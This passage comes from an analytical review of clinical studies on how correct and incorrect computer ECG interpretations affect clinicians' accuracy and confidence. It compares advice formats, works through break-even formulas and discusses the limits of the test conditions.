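A mammography study gives more direct evidence that confidence can change when the classification does not. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents assess mammograms alone and then reassess them four weeks later with the output of a real AI system. The residents changed their category of suspicion in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. They changed the category, their confidence or both in 24.3%, so only their confidence changed in 14.6%. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the AI, but no group reassessed the images unaided, so the study cannot show how many.

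### How strong the evidence on treatment is

The difference of 20 percentage points in treatment is fairly well established for this one tracing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35 points if the groups were about equal in size. The evidence that the readings stayed the same is much weaker. With about 52 residents in each group, the margin of error for a difference in readings is about 19 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a harm as large as the 7 or 8 points found in Brno.

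Even so, a modest shift towards ischaemia readings could not explain the difference in treatment. A p-value of 0.62 corresponds to a gap of about 5 percentage points between the groups, so the largest rise in ischaemia readings compatible with the data is about 24 points. A quarter of the unaided residents who read ischaemia recommended revascularisation. If the extra residents had done so at the same rate, the share recommending it would have risen by only 6 points.

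The comparison of 54% with 25% is less reliable than the one between the full groups. The residents gave their readings after seeing the statement, so it may have changed which kinds of residents are being compared. Suppose that, without the statement, 40 of 100 residents would read ischaemia and ten of those 40 would recommend revascularisation. The statement persuades eight other residents to read ischaemia, and all eight recommend the procedure. Eight cautious residents, who would have read ischaemia without recommending the procedure, distrust the machine and no longer read ischaemia. Forty residents still read ischaemia, but 18 of them (45%) now recommend revascularisation, although nobody who kept the same reading changed their recommendation.

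Such an exact exchange is unlikely, but the example shows that individual readings can change even when the totals stay equal. The subgroup was also small. Its p-value is about what you would get by comparing 14 of 26 residents with 5 of 20, and one different answer could have moved it above 0.05.

The comparison of 30% with 10% includes every resident, so it avoids this problem, but its validity depends on how the residents got their handouts. Southern and Arnsten describe the trial as quasi-randomised. Residents could not choose a version, because the stack was concealed, but colleagues who sit together may take neighbouring copies. If the versions were poorly mixed, one version could have gone to a larger share of the emergency residents than of the internal medicine residents, and the two specialties may well differ in how readily they recommend an urgent procedure.

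None of the residents saw a correct computer statement, so the experiment measured only the effect of wrong ones. If the tracing had shown real ischaemia, being swayed towards revascularisation could have helped the patient. It is also unclear whether residents respond in this way to other diagnoses. Delay can be dangerous in ischaemia, which gives doctors a reason to act on a warning even when they are not fully convinced by it, so a false reading of "left axis deviation" would be unlikely to have the same effect.

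Records from practice show that wrong computer readings can lead to wrong treatment, though they cannot separate the effect on diagnosis from the effect on treatment choice. The Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that 12 patients eventually received inappropriate anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, after physicians left the computer's errors uncorrected. These physicians apparently accepted both the diagnosis and the treatment that follows from it.

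### Confidence in Brno

The Brno fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10. The averages below cover only correct readings. The correlations cover all readings and measure how closely confidence followed the cardiologists' four grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| | Average confidence when correct: cardiology | Average confidence when correct: others | Correlation: cardiology | Correlation: others |
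|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 7.95 | 6.96 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correct statement | 8.40 | 7.47 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wrong statement | 7.76 | 7.05 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Fellows who gave the right answer were less confident when the computer's statement was wrong than when it was correct, by 0.64 points in cardiology and 0.42 points in the other specialties. Most of this gap again came from correct statements raising confidence. Compared with unaided readings, average confidence with a wrong statement was 0.19 points lower among cardiology fellows and 0.09 points higher among the other fellows.

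Wrong statements may have lowered the fellows' confidence more than these averages suggest, because the averages cover only correct readings. A fellow who rejects a wrong statement and gives the right diagnosis has probably found the tracing fairly easy, and would have been confident without the statement. Correct statements also let fellows get difficult tracings right, and they would be less sure of those. The correct readings made with wrong statements therefore come from easier tracings than those made with correct statements.

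Novotny and colleagues give a standard deviation of 4.04 for the cardiology fellows' average of 7.76, but the largest possible standard deviation for that average on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 3.9. Their other figures imply about 2.1, so 4.04 is probably a misprint for 2.04. Their abstract also misprints a correlation as "rho≈2". Correlations cannot exceed 1, and the table shows that this one should be about 0.2.

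A correlation of 0.2 is weak. If one picks a correct and an incorrect reading at random, the fellow will have been more confident in the correct one about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. The regression shows a similarly weak relationship. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.19, so a fellow with a 50% chance of being right would have about a 59% chance if their confidence were two points higher.

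Differences in how people use the rating scale do little to explain why the correlation is weak. In *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, adjusting for each fellow's rating habits raised the overall correlation only from 0.229 to 0.249. Cardiology fellows were also more confident than the others when their answers were dangerously incorrect.

Wrong statements seem to have weakened the link further. Among cardiology fellows, the correlation was 0.21 with no statement and 0.12 with a wrong one, a difference that would be only borderline statistically significant even if all the readings were independent. With the adjusted ratings, the correlation fell from 0.256 to 0.198 for cardiology fellows and from 0.190 to 0.151 for the others when the statement was wrong. The fall was slightly larger among the cardiology fellows, although Bond and colleagues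 conclude that wrong statements made confidence less informative especially outside cardiology.

### Confidence as a safeguard

Goodacre and colleagues advised junior doctors to ask for senior help with difficult ECGs. This works only if the doctors can tell which ECGs they are likely to misread. A hospital might go further and require a second opinion whenever a doctor reports low confidence.

Bond's team tested such a rule by training a decision tree, a program that learns a set of rules from past cases, to predict from a fellow's confidence whether the reading was correct. They tested it on a fifth of the readings, and it was right for 62.78% of them. Guessing that every reading was correct would have been right for 58.11%. Their best model, which also used information such as the fellow's age, experience and specialty, reached 64.67%, only 6.56 points better than that guess.

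The talk also gives the confidence model's sensitivity as 42.76% and its specificity as 77.64%. These figures fit the model's overall accuracy only if sensitivity refers to detecting incorrect readings. The model would then have flagged about 43% of the incorrect readings and wrongly flagged about 22% of the correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 readings.

| | Incorrect readings | Correct readings | Total |
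|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a second opinion | 179 | 130 | 309 |
| Not flagged | 240 | 451 | 691 |
| Total | 419 | 581 | 1,000 |

Senior doctors would have to check almost a third of the readings, and more than half of the incorrect ones would still go unchecked. Of the unchecked readings, 35% would be incorrect, compared with 42% of all readings. The rule would probably do somewhat better if it only had to catch serious mistakes, since the incorrect readings here apparently include those that the cardiologists graded as almost correct.

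Whether the computer's statement was correct predicted whether the fellow read the electrocardiogram correctly far better than the fellow's confidence did. In the single-statement round, predicting a correct reading for every correct statement and an incorrect reading for every wrong one would have been right about 76% of the time. But a doctor at the bedside does not know which statements are wrong, and a half-point drop in average confidence is too small to identify them when ratings typically vary by about 2 points from one reading to another.

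Confidence can also stay level while accuracy falls. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 primary care physicians and medical students to diagnose 21 pictures of eardrums, first alone and then with invented AI advice. On the three pictures for which the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, while average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Participants abandoned 174 of the 322 correct diagnoses of these pictures they had made alone, and corrected only 44 of their mistakes.

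Participants had been less sure of these three pictures from the start, with an average confidence of 3.2 compared with 4.0 for the others. Low confidence therefore helped identify difficult pictures, but it did not show that the advice had made matters worse. Participants who accepted the wrong advice may have become more confident while those who resisted it became less so, and the average would hide both changes. If so, a rule based on low confidence would send those who resisted the wrong advice for help rather than those who accepted it.

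*SPICED-ACS*, an ECG experiment by Knoery, Bond and colleagues, found a similar lack of response. It showed 91 clinicians 36 tracings, most of them with an invented percentage for the computer's certainty that the patient had a STEMI. The percentages had no detectable effect on the clinicians' own confidence (p = 0.528), and whether they pointed to the right answer made no detectable difference (p = 0.812).

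Knoery and colleagues report that the percentages improved accuracy, but their counts show lower accuracy with percentages. Clinicians were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with a percentage (73.7%) and, by subtraction, in 574 of 727 without one (79.0%). The tracings without percentages may have been easier, but clinicians' confidence did not differ detectably between the two sets of readings.

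## Several diagnoses, marked tracings and a first reading without help

Software could print several possible diagnoses instead of one, mark the relevant parts of the tracing, or withhold its advice until the physician has written down an unaided reading. Any of these might make a wrong computer reading easier to resist. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly with advice that always included the right answer.

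### Four diagnoses to choose from

In the last round of the Brno experiment, each tracing came with four diagnoses, only one of them correct, and the fellows had to pick one. Novotny and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.43 for this round (95% confidence interval 3.88 to 5.06), again compared with a single wrong statement. Compared with no statement, the odds ratio is about 3.2 (4.43 ÷ 1.40).

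When the computer gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, fellows were right in 34.5% of readings, averaged over the two groups. Multiplying the odds of a correct reading by 4.43 gives an accuracy of about 70% with the list of diagnoses.

| What the fellows saw | Approximate accuracy, both groups |
|---|---|
| No statement | 42% |
| One statement, wrong | 35% |
| One statement, correct | 86% |
| One statement, wrong half the time | 60% |
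| Four diagnoses, one correct | 70% |

Novotny and colleagues think the list worked because it removed anchoring. A reader who sees four candidate diagnoses can't settle on the first and has to compare them, which requires slower, more deliberate reasoning. The researchers suggest that manufacturers consider printing several diagnoses, each with a likelihood.

They also cite the fellows' confidence, which they say followed accuracy most closely in this round. Among cardiology fellows, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.23, compared with 0.21 with no statement. Among the other fellows, it fell from 0.21 to 0.18. These differences are too small to show that anyone reasoned more carefully.

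Guessing explains part of the gain. If fellows knew the answer in 42% of readings and picked at random from the four diagnoses in the rest, they would score 57%, which accounts for about half of the rise from 42% to 70%. If they could first rule out two of the four, they would score 71%.

The scoring may explain more of the gain. Like a correct single statement, the list supplied details that fellows sometimes left out of their own answers. In the 2015 study of unaided readings, the two groups were correct or almost correct 62.5% of the time on average. If they had picked the right diagnosis from a list of four in all of those cases and guessed in the rest, they would have scored 72%. So the whole gain could have appeared without any improvement in reasoning. This assumes that the three false diagnoses were not nearly the same as the right one, and Novotny and colleagues do not list them.

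Recognising a diagnosis is also easier than recalling it. The part of the gain that comes from this would be real, since a list that includes pericarditis may help a doctor who had not thought of it, as the computer's report seemed to do in Minnesota.

Another problem is that the fellows always used the list last, after reading the same 100 tracings twice, so any practice effect would make the list look more helpful than it was. Novotny and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a practice effect.

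Every list in that round of the Brno experiment included the right diagnosis, but a real machine's list would sometimes lack it. The fellows had to choose from the list, so a list without the right diagnosis would have forced an error. If only 86% of the lists had contained it, accuracy would have fallen to about 60%, no better than with single statements that were wrong half the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a list protects readers from a machine's errors.

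### Marked segments in Würzburg

Marks on the tracing direct the reader to the evidence without naming a diagnosis. Grundgeiger and colleagues compared such marks with a full written diagnosis and with the tracing alone. The 23 physicians, from the University Hospital Würzburg, had an average of 3.9 years' experience. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| | Tracing alone | Segments marked | Written diagnosis |
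|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (21 physicians) | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments (18 physicians) | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy, from 1 to 5 (23 physicians) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The written diagnosis raised accuracy by about 25 points (p = 0.009). The marks raised it by about 10 points, but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 25, so they may not have helped. The marks clearly changed where physicians looked, but those who spent more of their time on the relevant segments were no more accurate, perhaps because they still had to know what the marked shape meant.

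Many of the physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some said the marks disrupted how they usually read a tracing. One of the clinicians interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues had the same worry: "if it was drawing attention to one thing, you'd be necessarily neglecting another area". If so, even a correct mark could cause an error of omission if the tracing has a second, unmarked abnormality. But the interviews also suggest that marks leave the doctor more room than a finished diagnosis does to consider the patient's circumstances.

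Eye tracking could also help show whether misled readers overlook the contrary evidence or discount it. In Würzburg, physicians with a written diagnosis spent about the same share of their time on the relevant segments as physicians without one. But every written diagnosis was correct, so nobody knows whether physicians who accept a wrong one spend as much of their time on those segments.

The average score was only 80% even when the correct diagnosis was on the page. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians rejected the diagnosis because they couldn't find the evidence for it. If so, marks and a written diagnosis might work better together.

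### A first reading without help

The group tested that combination in a larger, preregistered experiment, with the plan published before they collected the data. They also varied when physicians saw the support, as the University of Würzburg's *Clinician-AI Protocols* confirms. Physicians either saw it immediately or first read the tracing alone. The figures below come from *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, which gives the sample as 58 physicians, mostly early in their careers.

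| Support | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 85 seconds |
| Diagnosis, shown immediately | 75% | 86 seconds |
| Diagnosis and marks, shown immediately | 76% | 101 seconds |
| Diagnosis, after a first reading alone | 70% | 57 seconds |
| Diagnosis and marks, after a first reading alone | 78% | 65 seconds |

All four kinds of support improved accuracy, but the differences between them are much less certain. Adding marks to the diagnosis raised accuracy by 1 point when the support came immediately and by 8 points when it came later. Both differences are smaller than the margin of error, which would be about 9 points if physicians' scores varied as much as in the 2025 study.

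The two-stage readings took 20 to 28 seconds less than readings without help, which is puzzling because a physician who reads a tracing without help and then looks at the computer's diagnosis should need at least as long as one who only does the first step. The recorded times may cover only one of the stages. Or physicians who knew that help was coming may have hurried the first reading, which would defeat its purpose.

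The support was always correct in this experiment too, so both Würzburg experiments measure only the benefit of correct advice, not the harm of wrong advice. A display that persuades more physicians to accept a correct diagnosis may well also persuade more of them to accept a wrong one, so the display that works best with perfect advice might work worst with faulty advice. The University of Würzburg plans a further experiment that varies how reliable the support is.

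### The order of reading when some advice is wrong

In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) had 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena read 20 tracings with diagnoses from a simulated AI system. Six of the diagnoses were deliberately wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to give an unaided diagnosis before seeing the advice and 23 to see it immediately. Both groups then saw a written explanation of the advice and could change their answers again.

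| | Less experienced readers | More experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided reading first** | | |
| Before the advice | 45% | 66% |
| After the advice | 63% | 68% |
| After the explanation | 67% | 69% |
| **Advice shown immediately** | | |
| After the advice | 83% | 82% |
| After the explanation | 82% | 82% |

Readers who saw the advice immediately were much more accurate than those who first read the tracings without it (p < 0.001). This surprised Cabitza and colleagues, who suggest that readers defend a diagnosis once they have committed to it, even against correct advice. Grauer and colleagues had earlier suspected the same.

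That would explain why the first group gained so little, but not why the second group did so well. The advice was right on only 70% of the tracings. In Brno, fellows outside cardiology were right in 86% of readings with a correct statement. If the less experienced readers in Siena did equally well with correct advice, they must have been right on about 75% of the tracings with wrong advice to reach 83% overall. Similar readers without advice were right on only 45% of all the tracings. Cabitza and colleagues think that another interpretation may provoke readers to reflect, but it is hard to believe that wrong advice improved their accuracy by 30 points.

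Unfinished questionnaires may be part of the explanation. If every reader had finished, there would have been 2,180 diagnoses, three per tracing from each reader in the first group and two from each reader in the second, but Cabitza and colleagues report 1,352 responses. If each response is one diagnosis, many are missing. The first five tracings always came with correct advice, so readers who stopped early saw advice that was right more than 70% of the time. This could have raised the scores in both groups, and it would distort the comparison between them if stopping early was more common in one group.

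The results on explanations give more direct evidence about wrong advice. Cabitza and colleagues looked at cases in which readers made a correct diagnosis unaided and the advice then contradicted it. Readers kept significantly fewer of these correct diagnoses after they had also seen the explanation. Yet their overall accuracy rose slightly, by 4 points in the less experienced group and 1 point in the other. A more persuasive display can therefore make wrong advice more harmful and still improve average accuracy.

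*Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) reports that a cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made eight of the 20 wrong or not fully relevant, including four of the six for the most difficult tracings. Correct explanations changed readers' diagnoses somewhat more often than faulty ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.126).

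The 2023 paper also reports that the advice changed about 15% of diagnoses, and that just under half of those changes led to a mistake. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where accuracy rose by 18 points among the less experienced readers. If nearly half the changes had led to mistakes, accuracy would have risen by only a point or two.

### Keeping the advice from the reader

Another arrangement never shows the computer's diagnosis to the physician. If the two disagree, a second physician reads the case, and the majority decides. In *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), this arrangement was the most accurate for knee scans, X-rays and endoscopy. For ECGs, showing the advice immediately was most accurate, at 82%. That figure comes from the same Siena experiment, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

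The paper's formula shows why hidden advice would work poorly for those tracings. It adds up the three ways in which the majority can be right: the first physician and the computer are both right, or only one of them is right and the second physician agrees with that one. If physicians are right 55% of the time, the computer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, then:

Accuracy = (0.55 × 0.70) + (0.45 × 0.70 × 0.55) + (0.55 × 0.30 × 0.55) = about 65%

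This does better than a physician working alone, and the computer's advice can't mislead the physicians because they never see it. But it does worse than the computer alone, because two fairly weak readers can outvote the computer when the computer is right.

### Stronger and weaker nudges

Software can also vary how prominently it presents its advice. In *Advancing Medical Decision-Making through Human-AI Collaboration*, Goutier, Dege and colleagues (2025) tested this with 58 people, including 25 paramedics and five medical students, who classified 16 single-lead tracings. Simulated advice was hidden, available on request, shown by default or already filled in on the answer form. Such nudges steer people's choices without removing any option. One group got the stronger nudges on tracings where the researchers expected a computer to do better than a person, while the other got the same nudges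 at random.

The first group was right in 52.4% of readings and the second in 43.5% (p = 0.0035), a relative improvement of 20%. Goutier and colleagues do not separate the results by type of nudge or by whether the advice was correct, so it remains unknown whether a wrong diagnosis does more harm when it is already filled in than when the reader has to ask for it. The researchers had also sorted the tracings by difficulty beforehand. In a hospital, the software would have to estimate when its diagnosis was likely to be better than the physician's, and if those estimates were poor, it would give some of its wrong diagnoses the strongest nudge.

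## The net effect of right and wrong statements

Printing a computer diagnosis on every tracing will help readers on some tracings and mislead them on others. Whether they do better on balance depends on the benefit of a correct statement, the harm of a wrong one and how often the computer is right. If s is the share of statements that are correct, b the benefit and h the harm, the average change in accuracy is:

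Net effect = s × b − (1 − s) × h

The net effect is zero when the gains and losses cancel out, and solving for s gives the break-even share:

Break-even share = h ÷ (b + h)

In the Madrid trial, b was 8.1 points and h was 14.7, so the break-even share is 14.7 ÷ (8.1 + 14.7), or 64%. Only half of the statements were correct, so the net effect was (0.5 × 8.1) − (0.5 × 14.7) = −3.3 points, which matches the fall from 45.3% to 42.0% over all 12 tracings. The loss could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 1.5 points even if every reading is treated as independent.

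### Break-even shares in Pittsburgh, Madrid and Brno

| Readers | Benefit | Harm | Break-even share | Net effect if 50% are correct | Net effect if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh residents | 15.0 | 8.4 | 36% | +3.3 | +12.7 |
| Madrid physicians | 8.1 | 14.7 | 64% | −3.3 | +5.8 |
| Madrid nurses (harm from five tracings) | 16.1 | 4.5 | 22% | +5.8 | +14.0 |
| Brno cardiology fellows | 36.0 | 7.2 | 17% | +14.4 | +31.7 |
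| Brno other fellows | 50.5 | 8.5 | 14% | +21.0 | +44.6 |

The Brno figures rely on unaided accuracy from the 2015 study, but Novotny and colleagues also directly measured a significant gain in accuracy when half of the computer's statements were wrong.

Some of the difference between Pittsburgh and Madrid may be chance, because the ranges for their break-even shares overlap. The confidence interval for the harm in Pittsburgh runs from about −2.5 to 19 points, so even if the benefit was exactly 15.0 points, the break-even share could be from zero to 56%. For Madrid, allowing for the uncertainty in both the harm and the benefit gives a range of about 44% to 93%.

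The results also depend on the choice of tracings. Without the tracing of complete heart block, the average benefit for the Madrid physicians is 2.5 points and the break-even share rises to 85%.

The break-even share depends on the readers. In Madrid, physicians and nurses interpreted electrocardiograms covering the same 12 diagnoses, but the share was about three times as high for physicians. The nurses were no better at resisting wrong statements, but they gave fewer correct answers on their own, so wrong statements had fewer to change. A low break-even share can therefore mean that readers are weak at interpreting electrocardiograms rather than hard to mislead.

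The answer format in the Brno experiment probably inflated the benefit. Counting almost correct answers as right could lower the benefit for cardiology fellows to as little as 15 points. Their break-even share would then be about a third, even if the harm stayed at 7.2 points. The experiment also measured the harm from planted errors, whereas the formula requires the harm on tracings that real software misreads.

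Averaging the trials would hide these differences. If the two Brno groups are first combined into one mean, the average across Pittsburgh, Madrid and Brno is a benefit of 22 points, a harm of 10 and a break-even share of 32%. From these averages, a hospital whose software was right 60% of the time would expect to gain 9 points, but it would lose 1 point if its physicians and tracings resembled those in Madrid.

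The last column of the table also assumes that benefit and harm stay the same when the computer is right more often. If physicians check a more reliable computer less, each wrong statement will do more harm.

### How often the software is right

In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, about 39% of 526 automatic readings were wrong, so s was about 61%. This gives a net gain of 5.9 points with the Pittsburgh figures for benefit and harm, but a net loss of 0.8 points with the Madrid figures. The software was wrong for 31.7% of patients under 60 and 46.4% of older ones, so with the Madrid figures the net effect would be a gain of 0.9 points for the younger group and a loss of 2.5 points for the older one.

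These are rough illustrations, partly because the study counted a whole reading as wrong if it missed an abnormality or reported a false one. A printout with the right rhythm and a false statement of ischaemia would count as one wrong reading, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers scored each finding separately. The software would probably have been right more than 61% of the time if the study had scored it that way.

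A single value of s also hides large differences between diagnoses. Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, compared the software's rhythm statements with expert readings of 2,112 tracings. The software was right on 88.0% of them. It correctly identified 95.0% of sinus rhythms but only 53.5% of other rhythms. That software is now about 20 years old, but a single average still hides differences of this kind.

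A physician doesn't know the true rhythm in advance, so the useful number is how often each kind of statement is right. In the same study, statements of sinus rhythm were right 93.2% of the time and statements of any other rhythm 59.3% of the time. The first figure is well above the Madrid break-even share of 64%, and the second is slightly below it. Putting the overall figure of 88.0% into the formula gives a gain of 5.4 points, but this result doesn't show that statements of rhythms other than sinus might be doing harm.

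Benefit and harm also vary by diagnosis. Most readers can recognise an ordinary sinus rhythm, so printing "sinus rhythm" may raise accuracy by only a percentage point or so. If a correct "sinus rhythm" statement raises accuracy by 1 point and a false one lowers it by 10, the statement has to be right 91% of the time for the benefit to equal the harm. Ideally, the benefit, the harm and how often the statement is right would all be measured for the same diagnosis, but the experiments are too small for that. Novotny and colleagues used 100 tracings and still judged their diagnostic groups too small to analyse separately.

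For some diagnoses, the software is reliable when it reports an abnormality but much less so when it reports none. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 tracings recorded before patients reached hospital, half of which showed a STEMI. The software reported 58 of the 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms, but 42 of the 142 tracings it did not flag (30%) showed a STEMI. In ordinary practice, far fewer than half of patients have a STEMI, so an unflagged tracing would be much less likely to show one. On the tracings it missed, the software most often printed "data quality prohibits interpretation" or "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". Either message probably does less harm than "normal ECG", because it gives the physician a reason to look again.

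Newer software can have the same weakness. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* tested an AI system on 681 patients with an abnormally thick heart muscle. Its reports of atrial fibrillation were correct 96.6% of the time. But it reported no abnormal diagnosis for 82.2% of the patients, although 74% had inverted T waves.

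The reverse happens when software looks for a rare disease. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MyoECG, a deep-learning model trained to detect cardiomyopathy, a group of heart muscle diseases. Ding and colleagues tested it on three large databases where 0.2% to 2.4% of people had the disease. Only 1.6%, 4.6% and 11.0% of its positive results were correct, all below the lowest break-even share in the table, while at least 98.9% of its negative results were correct. They therefore recommend using it to decide which patients need further tests, but not as a stand-alone diagnostic test where the disease is rare.

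This problem is less severe for atrial fibrillation because the condition is common in older patients. In the Swedish primary care study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, 91% of the software's 988 statements of atrial fibrillation or flutter were right. Statements of flutter were wrong more often than statements of fibrillation.

### When the reader and the computer make the same mistakes

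In GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?*, Kashou describes ECG software as a safety net that can detect a reader's oversights. The software can do this only when it is right and the reader would otherwise be wrong, and there may be few such cases.

*Computer-based rhythm diagnosis and its possible influence on nonexpert electrocardiogram readers* (Hakacova and colleagues, 2012) compared the rhythm diagnoses of three non-expert clinicians with those of two computer programs on 500 tracings. Neither program was significantly more accurate than the clinicians. When the clinicians were wrong, one program was right only 28% of the time and the other 25%. If the programs' errors had been unrelated to the clinicians' errors, a program with 85% accuracy would have been right in about 85% of those cases.

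Suppose that a clinician and a program each misread 150 of 1,000 tracings, and that the program is right on 28% of the clinician's errors. The results must then divide as follows:

| | Computer right | Computer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 808 | 42 |
| Clinician wrong | 42 | 108 |

The program can correct at most 42 wrong readings, but it can also introduce errors into up to 42 correct ones. A clinician who copied every statement would therefore be no more accurate than before. Accuracy improves only if the clinician accepts the computer's diagnosis more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Accepting 60% of the helpful suggestions and 30% of the harmful ones would correct about 25 readings and introduce about 13 errors, for a net gain of just over 1 percentage point.

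The 108 shared errors are also why agreement with a wrong statement is a poor measure of harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) provides an example from outside ECGs, a trial of an AI system for diagnosing lung tissue. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings pathologists made with its help, and their final diagnosis matched its error in 93. They had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those 93, and had changed from a right answer to a wrong one in only 12. Over the whole trial, 477 readings changed from wrong to right.

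### Trials that used the software's own output

When researchers show readers a program's ordinary output, they measure the net effect of its right and wrong statements. The largest such ECG study, by Kashou and colleagues, had 892 participants. Their accuracy rose by 15.1% when they had the computer report (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 16.0). Medical students gained the most, at 19.9%, and cardiology fellows the least, at 10.9%.

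A gain of 15 percentage points would be surprisingly large, because with the benefit and harm measured in Pittsburgh, software would have to be right every time to produce it. The participants may have had more to gain than the Pittsburgh residents, since GE HealthCare reports that 71.8% of them had received five hours or less of ECG training. The reported gain may also be a relative increase, in which case a group that started at 60% would have gained only 9 points. Practice may also account for part of the gain, because the aided reading always came second. Participants took 52 seconds less per tracing in that reading, compared with a saving of 15 seconds in the Minnesota trial.

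Kashou and colleagues do not say in their abstract how many of the 30 reports were wrong or how accurately participants read those tracings. Participants may have lost accuracy when the software was wrong and still gained accuracy overall. Co-author Ian Rowlandson is chief scientist of diagnostic cardiology at GE HealthCare, according to Mayo Clinic's *Computerized ECG interpretation software*. The company sells ECG software and uses the study to promote it, so separate results for right and wrong reports would be especially useful.

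In a study by Ding and colleagues, six cardiologists judged whether each of 403 tracings came from a patient with cardiomyopathy. A month later they judged the same tracings again, this time with MyoECG's result and its estimated probability. Of the 2,418 pairs of readings, 317 changed from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong, a net gain of 217 correct readings, or 9.0 percentage points.

The cardiologists' accuracy rose from 64.6% to about 73.6% with the model's help, while the model alone scored 82.9%. They would have doubled their gain by copying the model every time. The junior doctors in the trial by Goodacre and colleagues would also have done better this way.

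The counts give a rough estimate of benefit and harm. The model was wrong on about 17% of the tracings, or 414 readings. If all 100 readings that cardiologists changed from right to wrong were among those 414, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. If all 317 corrections were among the other readings, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points. Benefit and harm would then cancel out if the model were right about 60% of the time. It was right 83% of the time, so the cardiologists gained overall. Both 24 and 16 are upper limits, because some cardiologists may have changed their answers against the model's advice.

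Some of the changes would have happened without the model. If 10% of these readings had changed spontaneously (the low end of the range that Grauer and colleagues cite), with equal numbers getting better and worse, about 120 would have gone from right to wrong. That is more than the 100 that did, so the count doesn't show that the model misled anyone. Such spontaneous changes cancel out in the net gain, but any improvement from practice does not. No group reread the tracings without the model, so that improvement can't be separated from the model's effect.

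### Equal counts with unequal consequences

The net effect counts every correct diagnosis equally. In Madrid, the statements raised the share of physicians who recognised complete heart block by 35.8 percentage points, but lowered the share who recognised ventricular tachycardia by 19.0 points and pericarditis by 16.7. If 100 physicians read these three tracings, they would gain about 36 correct diagnoses and lose about 36, for a net effect of zero. But complete heart block may require an urgent pacemaker, ventricular tachycardia can lead to cardiac arrest within minutes, and pericarditis usually settles with anti-inflammatory drugs. The effect on patients would depend on what the physicians diagnosed instead and how soon somebody corrected them, which Martínez Losas and colleagues do not report.

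The formula can allow for unequal consequences. If losing a correct diagnosis does k times as much damage as gaining one does good, then:

Break-even share = (k × h) ÷ (b + k × h)

With k = 3, the break-even share rises from 36% to 63% in Pittsburgh and from 64% to 84% in Madrid. If the correct statements mostly identified emergencies and the wrong ones mostly concerned minor findings, k would be below 1 and the break-even share would fall.

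Nobody has measured k for these experiments, and it would differ between diagnoses. Some evidence suggests k can be high when physicians miss a heart attack. EMOttawa Blog's *Computer Based ECG Interpretation* (2021) cites a study in which the odds of dying within a year were 2.21 times as high when the treating hospital had not recognised an ST elevation, after adjustment for other risk factors. That study was observational, so patients with unrecognised elevations may have been sicker in ways the adjustment did not capture.

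Missing atrial fibrillation may lead to a stroke that anticoagulants could have prevented, and diagnosing it wrongly may lead to bleeding from anticoagulants the patient never needed.

In the MyoECG study, cardiologists using the model recognised more of the patients with cardiomyopathy (67.8% instead of 56.9%) and correctly cleared more of those without it (84.3% instead of 78.7%). The overall gain therefore did not come from accepting more false alarms. Ding and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 spoiled readings were missed cases and how many were false alarms. A false alarm would usually lead to a heart scan that finds nothing, while a missed case could leave a patient untreated and relatives unscreened for an inherited disease.

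## How case mix and test conditions limit the results

The benefits and harms used in these calculations come from tests in which mostly junior doctors read selected tracings without a patient present. Some of these conditions probably make wrong computer readings look less harmful than they are in practice, and others probably make them look more harmful.

### Rare and striking diagnoses

Test sets contain far more serious and unusual tracings than a doctor normally sees. In Brno, 23 of the 100 tracings showed life-threatening conditions and only 11 were normal. One of the 12 tracings in Madrid showed an accessory pathway. Chiu and colleagues searched the 49,889 reports that physicians at Cedars-Sinai had changed and found only about 26 in which the software had printed "WPW pattern", the usual name for the ECG signs of an accessory pathway.

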